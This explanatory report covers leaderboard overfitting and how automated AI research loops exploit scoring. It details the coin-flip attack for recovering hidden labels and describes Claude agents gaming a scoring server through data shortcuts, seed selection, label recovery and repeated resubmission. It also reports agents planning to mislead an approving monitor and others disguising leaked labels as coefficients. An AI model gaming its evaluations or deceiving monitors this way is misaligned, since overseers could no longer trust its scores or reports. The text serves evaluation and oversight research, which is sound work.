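Even with the key hidden and the network closed, a grader may accept work that doesn't complete the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The auditors told three leading models to look for ways to cheat but didn't show them the grading code. Using a language model as the judge and people to check its work, the auditors found exploits in 409 tasks (22%).

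In the audit, models instructed to cheat found exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which the Meta-Agent Challenge and RSIGym both use for final scores. This count measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often ordinary agents exploit them. But a proposer in an improvement loop could find such a weakness by trial and error. The audit also found several exploits in the same task, so fixing one may leave others open.

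## How a leaderboard's scores reveal its hidden labels

Even when no candidate can read the answer key, every score the evaluator returns depends on the key and can reveal information about it. Machine learning competitions ran into this problem long before language models began proposing improvements. The host, often the company Kaggle, publishes training data with labels and a set of test items without them. Competitors submit predicted labels for the test items. A public leaderboard shows their accuracy on some of these items, and when the competition closes, the host ranks everyone on the rest. In an improvement loop, the items behind the public leaderboard would be the selection set, and the others would be the sealed test set.

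The labels stay on the host's machine. Competitors send only predictions, not code, so a crashing program can't leak answers as one did in the Meta-Agent Challenge. But a competitor can still climb the public leaderboard without looking at the data.

### Four hundred lists of coin flips

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs only random guesses and their scores. Suppose the public leaderboard uses 4,000 items, each with one of two labels, and a competitor submits 400 lists of coin flips. A list gets 2,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, so most lists score between 49% and 51%.

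The competitor then inverts every list that scored below 50%, so a list with 1,970 correct labels becomes one with 2,030. The lists now average about 2,025 correct labels, or 50.6%. For the final submission, the competitor takes a majority vote of the 400 lists on each item.

On a typical item, the correct label receives an average of 202.5 of the 400 votes, with a standard deviation of 10. It wins unless its count falls at least a quarter of a standard deviation below average, so it wins about 60% of the time. A submission made entirely of coin flips therefore scores about 60% on the leaderboard. The same method gets 50% on new data, because the leaderboard scores contained no information about the new labels.

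Blum and Hardt discard the lists that score below half instead of inverting them. That leaves about 200 lists, and the vote reaches about 57%. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) inverts the low-scoring lists. In its simulation, 1,000 submissions on 1,000 labels raised the score from 50% to about 80%, and the calculation above predicts 79%.

For k submissions and n labels, with k well below n, the inverting attack gives

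accuracy shown ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) √(k/n)

Each list's edge over chance is proportional to 1/√n. Across k lists, the total edge grows in proportion to k, but the random variation in the vote grows only as √k, so the vote's edge over chance grows as √(k/n). Hardt (2017) proved this rate in *Climbing a shaky ladder* for a version that discards the weak lists.

| Submissions on 4,000 labels | Submissions on 200 labels | Accuracy shown | Accuracy on new data |
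|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 55% | 50% |
| 400 | 20 | 60% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 69% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 79% | 50% |

The damage comes from using the scores to build the next submission. If the competitor had only reported the best of the 400 random lists, the leaderboard would have shown about 52%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that for k submissions chosen in advance and scored on n labels, the likely error grows only as √(log k / n). A competitor who sees exact scores can recover all 4,000 labels in at most 4,001 submissions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls.

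Few agent benchmarks have two-way labels, but a proposer can create a two-way choice. Suppose two of the company's candidates each answer 110 of the 200 selection questions correctly, and each always gives the same answer to a given question. Both are right on 80 questions, and on 60 others exactly one of them is right, 30 each. Without reading any selection questions, the proposer could write a candidate that uses a random-looking function of each question's text to choose which of the two systems answers it. If the proposer made 60 such candidates and combined them by the same inverting and voting, the result would get about 47 of the 60 contested questions right instead of 30. The selection score would rise from 110 to about 127, with no improvement on new questions.

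### Rounding scores and limiting submissions

According to Blum and Hardt, Kaggle limited overfitting mainly by restricting how often competitors could resubmit, and to some extent by rounding the scores. It rounded to five decimal places. The attack works even if scores are accurate only to about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points. Their proof that the attack works therefore covers this rounding on any leaderboard with up to ten billion labels.

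Much coarser rounding doesn't protect the labels either. If the leaderboard showed only whole percentages, nearly half of the 400 random lists would show 50%, and the competitor could leave them out. The remaining lists score furthest from 50%, and a vote among them would reach about 61%. That is slightly better than the plain vote with exact scores, because the plain vote gives weak lists the same weight as strong ones.

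Publishing only ranks, not scores, can also reveal the labels. Zheng describes a competitor with two accounts on a leaderboard that ranks everyone exactly. The competitor submits a random list of labels from one account, then the same list with one label changed from the other, and sees which ranks higher. By repeating this and alternating between the accounts, the competitor eventually gets every label right. A loop that promotes any candidate that beats the current system by even one question leaks information in the same way. This is true even if the loop tells the proposer only what was promoted, as REUSE does in a later section.

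Capping submissions reduces the false gain, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions. Cutting the 400 submissions to 100 lowers the false gain from ten percentage points to five. A small test set needs a very tight cap, because 20 submissions on 200 labels produce the same false gain as 400 on 4,000. Competitors can also get around a cap by opening more accounts. The next section describes work in which Anthropic tried capping AI agents' submissions.

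### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give a competitor a new score only for a clear improvement. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses error rates, so lower is better:

1. Choose a step size η, and set the best error so far, R, to infinity.
2. Receive a submission and compute its error E on the hidden labels.
3. If E is below R − η, replace R with E, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise leave R as it is.
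4. Show the competitor R, and wait for the next submission.

With a step size of 0.01 and a best error of 0.40, the competitor sees 0.40 again after a submission with an error of either 0.393 or 0.70. A submission with an error of 0.384 lowers the displayed error to 0.38.

The coin-flip attack gets very little information from this. Even with no margin, only six or seven of 400 random lists would, on average, beat every earlier list. The competitor learns nothing about the order of the rest, so the vote has too few useful lists to combine.

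The Ladder's guarantee concerns what Blum and Hardt call leaderboard error. This is the largest gap, at any time in the competition, between the displayed R and the lowest true error of any submission so far. With a suitable step size, the Ladder keeps it with high probability to the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for any strategy the competitor uses. The proof counts the possible histories. An ordinary leaderboard with n labels can return n + 1 different scores each time, so after k submissions there are up to (n + 1)^k histories, and the competitor's next submission may be different in each. The Ladder's figure can fall only about 1/η times, and between those falls every response is the same. There are so few possible histories that, with enough labels, the measured error is probably close to the true error for every submission that could arise in any of them.

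The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so making many more has little effect on the bound. But a tight bound requires a very large number of labels. For 400 submissions on 4,000 labels, the expression is about 0.15 before multiplying by the constant. For 200 submissions on 200 questions it is about 0.38, which guarantees almost nothing. Zheng estimates that, ignoring logarithms, a precision of 0.1 takes about a thousand labels and a precision of 0.01 takes a million. Benchmarks used to test agents are too small for the bound to justify the Ladder, so the case for it has to come from experiments.

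### Tests of the Ladder, and attacks on it

The right step size is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also wrote a version without one. It compares each new submission with the best earlier one, item by item, and accepts the new one if it improves by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. This is roughly a one-sided significance test at the 0.15 level. They call this a heuristic because the usual statistics for such a test don't hold when a competitor adapts to earlier results.

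In a simulation with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 private ones, the coin-flip attack produced a large false gain on a Kaggle-style leaderboard but no gain on the private labels. The version without a step size kept the error no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists, even against an attack tuned to work better against it.

They then reran a real competition, Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction challenge. It had 200 teams and 12,000 test items, 3,600 of them used for the public leaderboard. Using the Ladder on the 1,785 submissions they could process barely changed the rankings. Two entries in the private top ten swapped places, and three moved in the public top ten. The differences were not statistically significant.

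This shows that the Ladder would have done honest competitors very little harm, but it is no evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice. The competition had hardly any overfitting to prevent, and the 50 leading submissions even did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones. The competitors were also responding to Kaggle's ordinary scores, and they might have worked differently if most submissions had returned no new score.

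Zheng found an attack on the version of the Ladder without a step size. The competitor submits a list with equal numbers of each label, then repeatedly flips one label of each kind. If both changes are right, the number of correct labels rises by two. The Ladder requires a margin of only about 1.4 labels for such a small change, so it accepts the new list, which confirms both labels. A loop using this rule would promote a candidate that corrected two answers on the selection questions and made no others wrong, and a few question-specific hints can produce that gain.

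Hardt's 2017 paper also describes an attack on the original Ladder. A competitor who is sure of some labels can get them wrong on purpose, then correct a few at a time. The steady improvement triggers new scores, which also reveal how accurate the guesses on the uncertain items are. Hardt proposes adding random noise to the comparison and to the displayed score, which improves the error bound from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations, noise three times as large as the chance variation in a random list's score removed most of the false gain. Noise of that size is about 2.4 percentage points on 4,000 labels, which a competition might accept, but more than 10 points on 200 questions, which would hide most real improvements.

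Opening more accounts weakens the Ladder too, because it stores a separate best score for each account. Zheng proves a version of the guarantee for a competitor with M accounts. Its bound grows with the cube root of M, so eight accounts double it. If a competitor uses a new account for every submission, the Ladder reveals every score to within its rounding. Several proposers that share their results have the same advantage as one competitor with several accounts, so a loop that runs them in parallel should keep a single best score for all of them.

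### Thresholdout

The Ladder gives a competitor no information about how a rejected submission scored. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, an algorithm that answers every query until a budget runs out, but usually with a number the analyst could have calculated alone. It uses a training set and a holdout set from the same source. The analyst can see all of the training set but can access the holdout set only through the algorithm.

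A query is a request for the average of some quantity, such as the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. Thresholdout computes this average on both the training set and the holdout set and compares the two. If they differ by less than a threshold, say 0.04, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two averages are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering queries when the budget runs out.

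Thresholdout adds noise to its threshold at the start and redraws that noise each time a query uses up some of the budget. It adds separate noise to every comparison and to any holdout average it releases. Without the comparison noise, an analyst could adjust a query slightly until the response changed, and so work out the holdout average exactly. The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that no single item in the holdout set can much affect the probability of any response. Dwork and colleagues show that an analyst who gets only such responses is unlikely to overfit the holdout set.

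In their main experiment, the labels are random, so no classifier can do better than 50%. The training and holdout sets have 10,000 items each, and every item has 10,000 attributes unrelated to its label. The analyst keeps attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction on both sets, selects the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and builds a classifier from them. The classifier appears to be more than 63% accurate on an ordinary holdout set but gets 50% on fresh data. When the analyst has to check the correlations through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stays within about 0.04 of the truth. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes are weakly correlated with the label, the analyst still finds a good classifier.

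*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), a blog post about the method, gives the limit on queries that overfit as roughly the square of the number of items in the holdout set. The total number of queries can be far larger. The post also compares a competition's leaderboard to a benchmark that a company uses repeatedly to test changes to its system, which is very close to an improvement loop.

However, the limit describes how the method scales, and its constants are very large. Suppose a designer wants 400 answers that are all within ten percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, and sets a budget of ten. Under Dwork and colleagues' theorem, that guarantee needs a holdout set of about 16 million items. A fresh test set of about 480 items for each query would give the same guarantee with fewer than 200,000 items in total. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof aren't meant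 for direct use, and their experiment uses less noise than the proof requires.

Thresholdout also works badly on small sets because their scores are noisy. The company in the running example has 100 search questions and 200 selection questions. Even for a candidate that overfits neither set, chance alone would make the two scores differ by more than four points about half the time. The budget would soon run out, mostly on these chance differences rather than on real overfitting.

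### The limit on answering adaptive queries

The Ladder and Thresholdout both limit what they reveal, as any efficient method must. Hardt and Ullman, and separately Steinke and Ullman, proved in 2014 that no computationally efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries from n items. The proof assumes a worst-case analyst who chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, and it relies on a standard assumption from cryptography. Slower algorithms can answer far more queries, but their running time makes them impractical.

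The theorem applies to algorithms that must give an accurate estimate for every submission. It does not apply to the Ladder, which only has to keep track of the best submission and so can ignore most of the others and reveal nothing about them. Thresholdout narrows the problem differently, since it needs an estimate from the holdout set only when a query overfits the training set.

Leaderboards only partly avoid the difficulty of answering general queries. Hardt's 2017 paper shows how to turn any accurate leaderboard algorithm into one that answers fewer general queries, by encoding each query as a series of submissions. A leaderboard with a much better guarantee than n^(−0.4) would therefore also be progress on the general problem, where researchers have been stuck.

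For a loop with 200 selection questions, n² is 40,000, and few loops run that many candidates. The coin-flip attack does serious damage with far fewer, so the hardness result is not the practical limit for an ordinary loop. The hardness result does show that no efficient scoring rule can keep reporting an accurate score for every candidate indefinitely.

### How much people have overfitted

Studies of what researchers have actually done are much more reassuring than the theory, which describes the worst that a competitor could do. Recht and others (2019) made a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) discusses this kind of replication for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. Researchers built each new test set by the original procedure,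 then ran many existing models on it.

Every model did substantially worse on the new images. But the models that had done better on the old test set also did better on the new one, and plotting the new scores against the old ones gave nearly a straight line. The newer models generally scored higher, and their designers had had longer to adapt to the old test set. If adaptation had caused the drop, these models should have lost the most, but on CIFAR-10 the best models lost the least. The textbook attributes the drop to small differences between the old and new images, since models often do worse on data from even a slightly different source.

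Roelofs and others (2019) likewise found little adaptive overfitting in Kaggle competitions. The photo competition that Blum and Hardt reran fits this picture.

The textbook offers two explanations but says they probably don't account for everything. One is that researchers submit similar kinds of model, not random guesses. These models are trained on the same data and tend to get the same items wrong, so each new score reveals little about individual labels. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* found that image models agree with each other far more than their accuracy alone would imply. Blum and Hardt found the same among the top 50 photo submissions.

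The other explanation is that researchers tend to ignore small improvements, because a model slightly better than the previous best is hard to publish. Blum and Hardt point out that using a holdout set only to check whether a model does much better than the previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand.

### Which explanations apply to an automated proposer

Candidates in many loops are probably similar too. When a loop changes only the harness, every candidate uses the same language model, and most will fail on the same hard questions. General changes, such as opening more search results, also affect many questions at once and can't be fitted closely to any of them.

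The agent in the first section that submitted one decision threshold after another to the grading service shows how strong this protection can be. Moving the threshold only changes where a fixed classifier's ranking of the n items is split, so the agent can produce at most n + 1 different sets of predictions, however many thresholds it tries. Picking the best of 128 thresholds is improper, but it inflates the score far less than combining 128 unrelated guesses by vote could.

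The protection disappears when a proposer writes rules for particular questions or sends different questions to different systems, both of which are ordinary programming techniques. Loops that merge the best parts of several earlier candidates also work much like the coin-flip vote, since they combine the variants that scored above average. People rarely build a submission from random variations this way because they can see that it makes no sense, but a loop that keeps whatever raises the score has no such check.

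Researchers' indifference to small gains doesn't carry over to automated loops by default. Many loops promote a candidate for a one-question lead, and many also store every losing candidate's score where the proposer can read it. A designer can build the same restraint into the promotion rule by requiring a clear margin and showing the proposer no new score unless a candidate meets it. This is easier to enforce on a program than on a research community, but it slows the loop because real improvements are often small, and the proposer gets no credit for them until they add up to the required margin.

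The amount of reuse also differs greatly. The 200 teams in the photo competition made about nine submissions each on 3,600 public items. A loop that runs 200 candidates on 200 questions makes one submission for every question, and all the results go to a single proposer. At that ratio the coin-flip attack reaches 79%. An ordinary proposer would overfit much less, but the studies of ImageNet and Kaggle can't show how much less, because they measured people working with far more test data.

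## Anthropic's automated researchers and their remote scoring server

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that is much closer to an automated improvement loop than a Kaggle competition is. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, that spent five days looking for better ways to train a language model. The agents could send as many sets of predictions as they liked to a remote server, which held the answer key and returned a score for each submission. They couldn't read the key, but they found several ways to raise their scores without doing the research.

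### Learning from a weak teacher

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model (the teacher) labels training examples for a stronger one (the student). The teacher makes many mistakes, and a good method gets the student to outperform it. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small open model, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better.

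The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the teacher's accuracy, a is the student's accuracy when trained with the method under test, and s is the student's accuracy when trained on the true labels. If w is 60%, a is 75% and s is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and the agents shared their findings and code. One of their methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example. It used this estimate and the untrained student's predictions to correct the labels, then trained the student on them.

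### Predictions out, scores back

Wen and colleagues removed the true labels for both training and test data from the agents' sandboxes. To try an idea, an agent trained a student model, ran it on the test examples and submitted the predictions to the remote scoring server. No candidate ran where the answer key was stored, so none could leak it through an error message, as one did in the Meta-Agent Challenge. But the agents had the text of every test example.

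Some of the test data came from the same collections as the training data. The rest came from other collections, to catch methods that worked only on familiar material. But agents could make unlimited submissions, so they could choose methods by their scores on both parts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set essentially a validation set. The 0.97 score therefore includes whatever the agents gained by fitting those particular examples.

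### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents exploited patterns in the data. In a task that involved judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agent then ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer every time. For a similar task with computer programs, Wen and colleagues had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the labels. An agent worked out which programs came from the same model and which of these groups contained more correct programs.

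In the coding task, agents also wrote their own tests and ran the programs against them. This is a sensible way to check a program, but it doesn't require the teacher or the student, so it doesn't measure weak-to-strong supervision.

Other agents exploited repeated scoring. Training a model involves random choices set by a number called a seed, so the same method produces a slightly different student with each seed. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Some of each gain may have been real, since some seeds do produce better models, but some was luck on the test examples.

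Finally, agents compared the scores of different submissions to recover the hidden labels of the five test examples they were least sure of. The server worked as intended and kept the answer key secret, but its scores were precise enough to reveal individual labels.

Moving the key to another machine could not prevent the first two methods, which need only the test examples. The last two methods extract information about the true labels from the scores. This is a serious problem in weak-to-strong research, because the experiment is meant to show what a student can learn without those labels.

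The researchers hadn't predicted any of this and discovered it only by running the agents. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around the patches. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified hacked entries, and gives the mathematics and coding shortcuts as examples. It doesn't say how many it found or estimate how many it missed.

Label recovery on this scale can't explain much of the 0.97. Suppose the test set has 1,000 examples and the gap between the teacher and the fully trained student is 15 percentage points, or 150 examples. An agent that is unsure of five labels will probably guess two or three of them correctly, so learning all five adds about 0.02 to its PGR. Repeated seed selection could add more, and an agent could recover more than five labels.

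### Would a cap on submissions have helped?

Wen and colleagues say that unlimited submissions made the reward hacking worse, but that only a very tight cap, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, suppresses it. They report that under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same hacks.

Ten submissions per "hundreds of hours" is a very low limit. If the phrase means 300 hours, the nine agents' 800 hours would allow about 27 submissions, or three each. A training run took less than two hours, so an agent could train more than forty students in its share of the time but score only three of them, and would have almost no feedback to learn from.

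Wen and colleagues don't publish hacking rates for different caps, so the claim rests on their experience of running the system. It is still plausible, because an agent that runs the test programs needs only one submission to benefit, and an agent can recover five labels with a few. A cap does more against seed selection, but lowering it may reduce false gains from repeated scoring only in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions allowed.

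The claim is also about whether hacks appear, not how much they add to the score. Under a cap of 100, an agent might still recover five labels and pick the best of twenty seeds, but it couldn't do so for hundreds of rounds. A designer who wants a trustworthy score may accept a small distortion. A moderate cap could therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't completely stop any type of hack, though Wen and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle whether it is.

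They also don't report trying less informative scores. A rule like the Ladder, which shows a new score only after a clear improvement, would have hidden the effect of changing a single prediction, but it would not have addressed the shortcuts in the data.

### Mathematics and coding as the real test

Because agents found so many shortcuts in mathematics and coding, Wen and colleagues used only the chat data for the main search and kept the other two tasks for checking whether methods generalised. Tasks that are easy to game can still fairly test a method developed on another task, because an agent working on chat data cannot look for patterns in the mathematics answers, and any chat labels it has recovered are useless for mathematics.

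They applied two of the agents' best methods to the new tasks, adjusting only the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the best human-tuned result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code. Adjusting the settings may have raised the scores a little, and two methods are a small sample. Even so, these results are better evidence of real progress than the 0.97, because neither seed selection nor label recovery on the chat test could have produced them.

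Test data from other collections was much less useful for detecting shortcuts. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on this unfamiliar test data. That makes sense, since the most common answer to a problem is likely to be right in more than one collection. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correction method, which had scored 0.78 on chat data. Accuracy on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production", but the trial was too limited to show that.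 Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the model's preferences was too crude, because they tried only a forced choice between two options. The trial shows that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee a useful method for large ones, but it can't show whether the agents had overfitted their test set.

### Submitting a model instead of predictions

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a follow-up with a different scoring arrangement. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a team could work for up to 48 hours.

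This time the agents submitted a trained model. A separate evaluator ran it on the benchmarks and returned the scores, so the agents never needed the test questions. They knew which benchmarks they were optimising and how the untrained model had scored on each. For every benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the model had achieved:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

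The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. A model that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. If it makes no progress on one of the three, it scores zero. This makes it harder to get a high overall score by doing well on a single benchmark.

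Another benchmark for each behaviour was held out. Only the evaluator could read its data, which belonged to a separate user account. The table uses Chen and colleagues' full list of benchmarks, and its last column shows the best method's overall score on the benchmarks it optimised.

| Behaviour to correct | Optimised benchmarks | Held-out benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |
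| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 79% |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI | 41% |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
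| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with two people in new occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | European data-protection cases from PrivaCI-Bench | 57% |
| Reward hacking | Tests with revealed rewards and editable grading rubrics | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | 96% |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, stated confidence, AbstentionBench | SciQ | 39% |

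Submitting a model blocks several of the tricks from April. An agent without the test questions can't run them as programs or look for patterns in them. It also can't change the answer to one question to see whether the score changes. But it can still submit several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score, even if that score was due to luck.

The benchmarks come from public sources and the agents could search the web, so an agent might still train a model on the test questions without getting them from the evaluator. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues rely on a monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, that reads each method's code before training and rejects any use of benchmark data. A second monitor checks that the agent's written description matches the code, and the evaluator does not score a method that hasn't passed.

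Nobody has run the same task with both kinds of submission. The August study also used a newer model, different tasks and stricter monitoring, so any difference in cheating between the two studies can't be attributed to the scoring arrangement alone.

### How far the gains carried over

For all ten behaviours, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents made some real improvement, because neither they nor the leaderboard had used that benchmark. The evidence is weaker for power seeking and privacy, where the held-out questions came from a benchmark the agents had also optimised for.

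The percentages in the table are a less reliable guide to the size of the improvement. Each is the best result from many attempts, around 150 for most behaviours, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards. Every method also had to pass a check on general ability, but the check could miss a drop of about ten points. All ten winning methods scored lower than the untrained model at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

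Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to choose among the top three methods for each behaviour, which made it a selection set for the later tests. They then tested the chosen method on larger models and with Petri, which served as the sealed test. In Petri, one language model holds a difficult conversation with the model under test and another rates its behaviour. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the trained models scored as safer in Petri for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

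Optimising several benchmarks seems to have been essential. Chen and colleagues gave a prompt injection team only one benchmark to optimise. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model did worse than before training. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, and each team optimised a different benchmark. All three teams raised their own scores, but the average change on the measures they hadn't optimised was close to zero.

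This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that an agent can't overfit a benchmark if it never sees the test examples. The agents evidently learned something that worked on one benchmark but not on others that measure the same behaviour. They may have fitted the benchmark's question style or grading method rather than its individual questions. Testing on fresh questions in the same style would help show which.

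Training a model to refuse more requests, including harmless ones, can raise its jailbreak score. On HarmBench, the methods that a separate check rejected for this reason closed 80.1% of the gap, while those it accepted closed 28.6%. Without that check, the loop would have promoted a less useful model.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues checked whether methods with higher scores continued to produce safer models. For two behaviours, they took methods from different positions on the leaderboard and tested them with Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

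| | Untrained model | Middling method | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because the later gains would be specific to the optimised benchmarks. But real improvements might also shrink as a model gets safer. Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each of two behaviours are too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

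In a separate trial, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten behaviours in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents were optimising their Petri score in this trial, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

### What monitoring found

Chen and colleagues had language models search the records of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, for cheating. Claude Sonnet 5 divided each record into sections and rated how suspicious each section was from 1 to 5. If any section scored 4 or more, the attempt was flagged and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the whole record. The review confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4%. None became a winning method, and only one reached the top three for its behaviour.

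In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting closely resembles the seed selection in the April study, and it was the only kind of cheating that reached a top three. An evaluator could store each model's first score and return it for any resubmission, although an agent could get around this by making a trivial change to the model.

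Ten attempts involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the monitor that approved methods before training. These categories overlap. One agent planned to call its training examples generic, although they were modelled on the types of instruction in a benchmark. Chen and colleagues don't describe any agent reading the held-out data or recovering labels from scores.

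The true rate of cheating may be higher than the monitor found. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. But they don't report testing the monitor on planted cheating, which would give an estimate of how much it misses.

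*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) analyses 923 summaries of cheating by research agents. About three quarters involved leaked evaluation labels, and a review panel caught 97% of those. In 32 summaries, agents used a subtler method that is hard to catch. They fitted a model to the leaked labels and put only its coefficients into their submission, disguised as knowledge of the subject, so a reviewer reading the code would find plausible numbers and no labels.

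## What Meta-Harness and later proposers read about their failures

Anthropic's agents in the April experiment got only scores from the server, so they had to work out why a method had failed. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop whose proposer can read the code, scores and full execution traces of every earlier candidate. A trace is the record of a run, including the prompts the harness built, the model's outputs, the tools it called and what it stored in memory.

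Traces help a proposer find bugs, but they also contain the questions and sometimes the answers. Later systems show the proposer less, though not always to keep the questions and answers secret.

### Full traces in Meta-Harness

The proposer, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites the harness around a fixed language model. It uses ordinary command-line tools to search each candidate's folder of code, scores and traces. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens (word fragments that models read), while the earlier methods that Lee and colleagues compare supply 100 to 30,000 per step. In a ten-round run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round, about 41% of them code and 40% traces.

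The log of that run shows how the proposer used them. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The first two candidates each fixed a plausible bug but also added instructions to clean up at the end of a task, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer noticed that they shared these instructions and concluded that the agent was deleting things it still needed. Its third candidate kept two of the fixes without the instructions and scored 63.3%. The best candidate of the run came after three more failures, when the proposer left the existing code alone and added a list of the machine's files and installed software to the agent's first prompt.

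The proposer could see what the first two candidates had in common from their code and scores, but it needed the traces to see the agent deleting things. It may still have been explaining noise. If each candidate ran the 89 tasks once, a drop of 5.6 points means it solved five fewer tasks, and luck could account for much of that.

Lee and colleagues tested whether traces matter on three text classification tasks: predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. They ran the search with three kinds of feedback, each of which let the proposer read earlier candidates' code and scores.

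| Added to code and scores | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Runs that beat a prompt with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Summaries written by a language model | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

Full traces added about 15 points to both the median and the best score, while summaries added almost nothing to the median and lowered the best. These appear to be search-set accuracies, since the figures for full traces match ones that Lee and colleagues label as search-set results elsewhere. A proposer that reads traces of the search questions is the most likely to overfit to them, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of full traces. Lee and colleagues don't give test scores for the two versions with less feedback.

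The selected harness scored 48.6% on the new questions in the test set, compared with 40.9% for the best harness designed by people. On nine other classification datasets that the search had never used, it averaged 73.1% against 70.2%. Full traces therefore didn't just produce a harness that had memorised the search set, but it is unknown how much more they help on new questions than scores alone.

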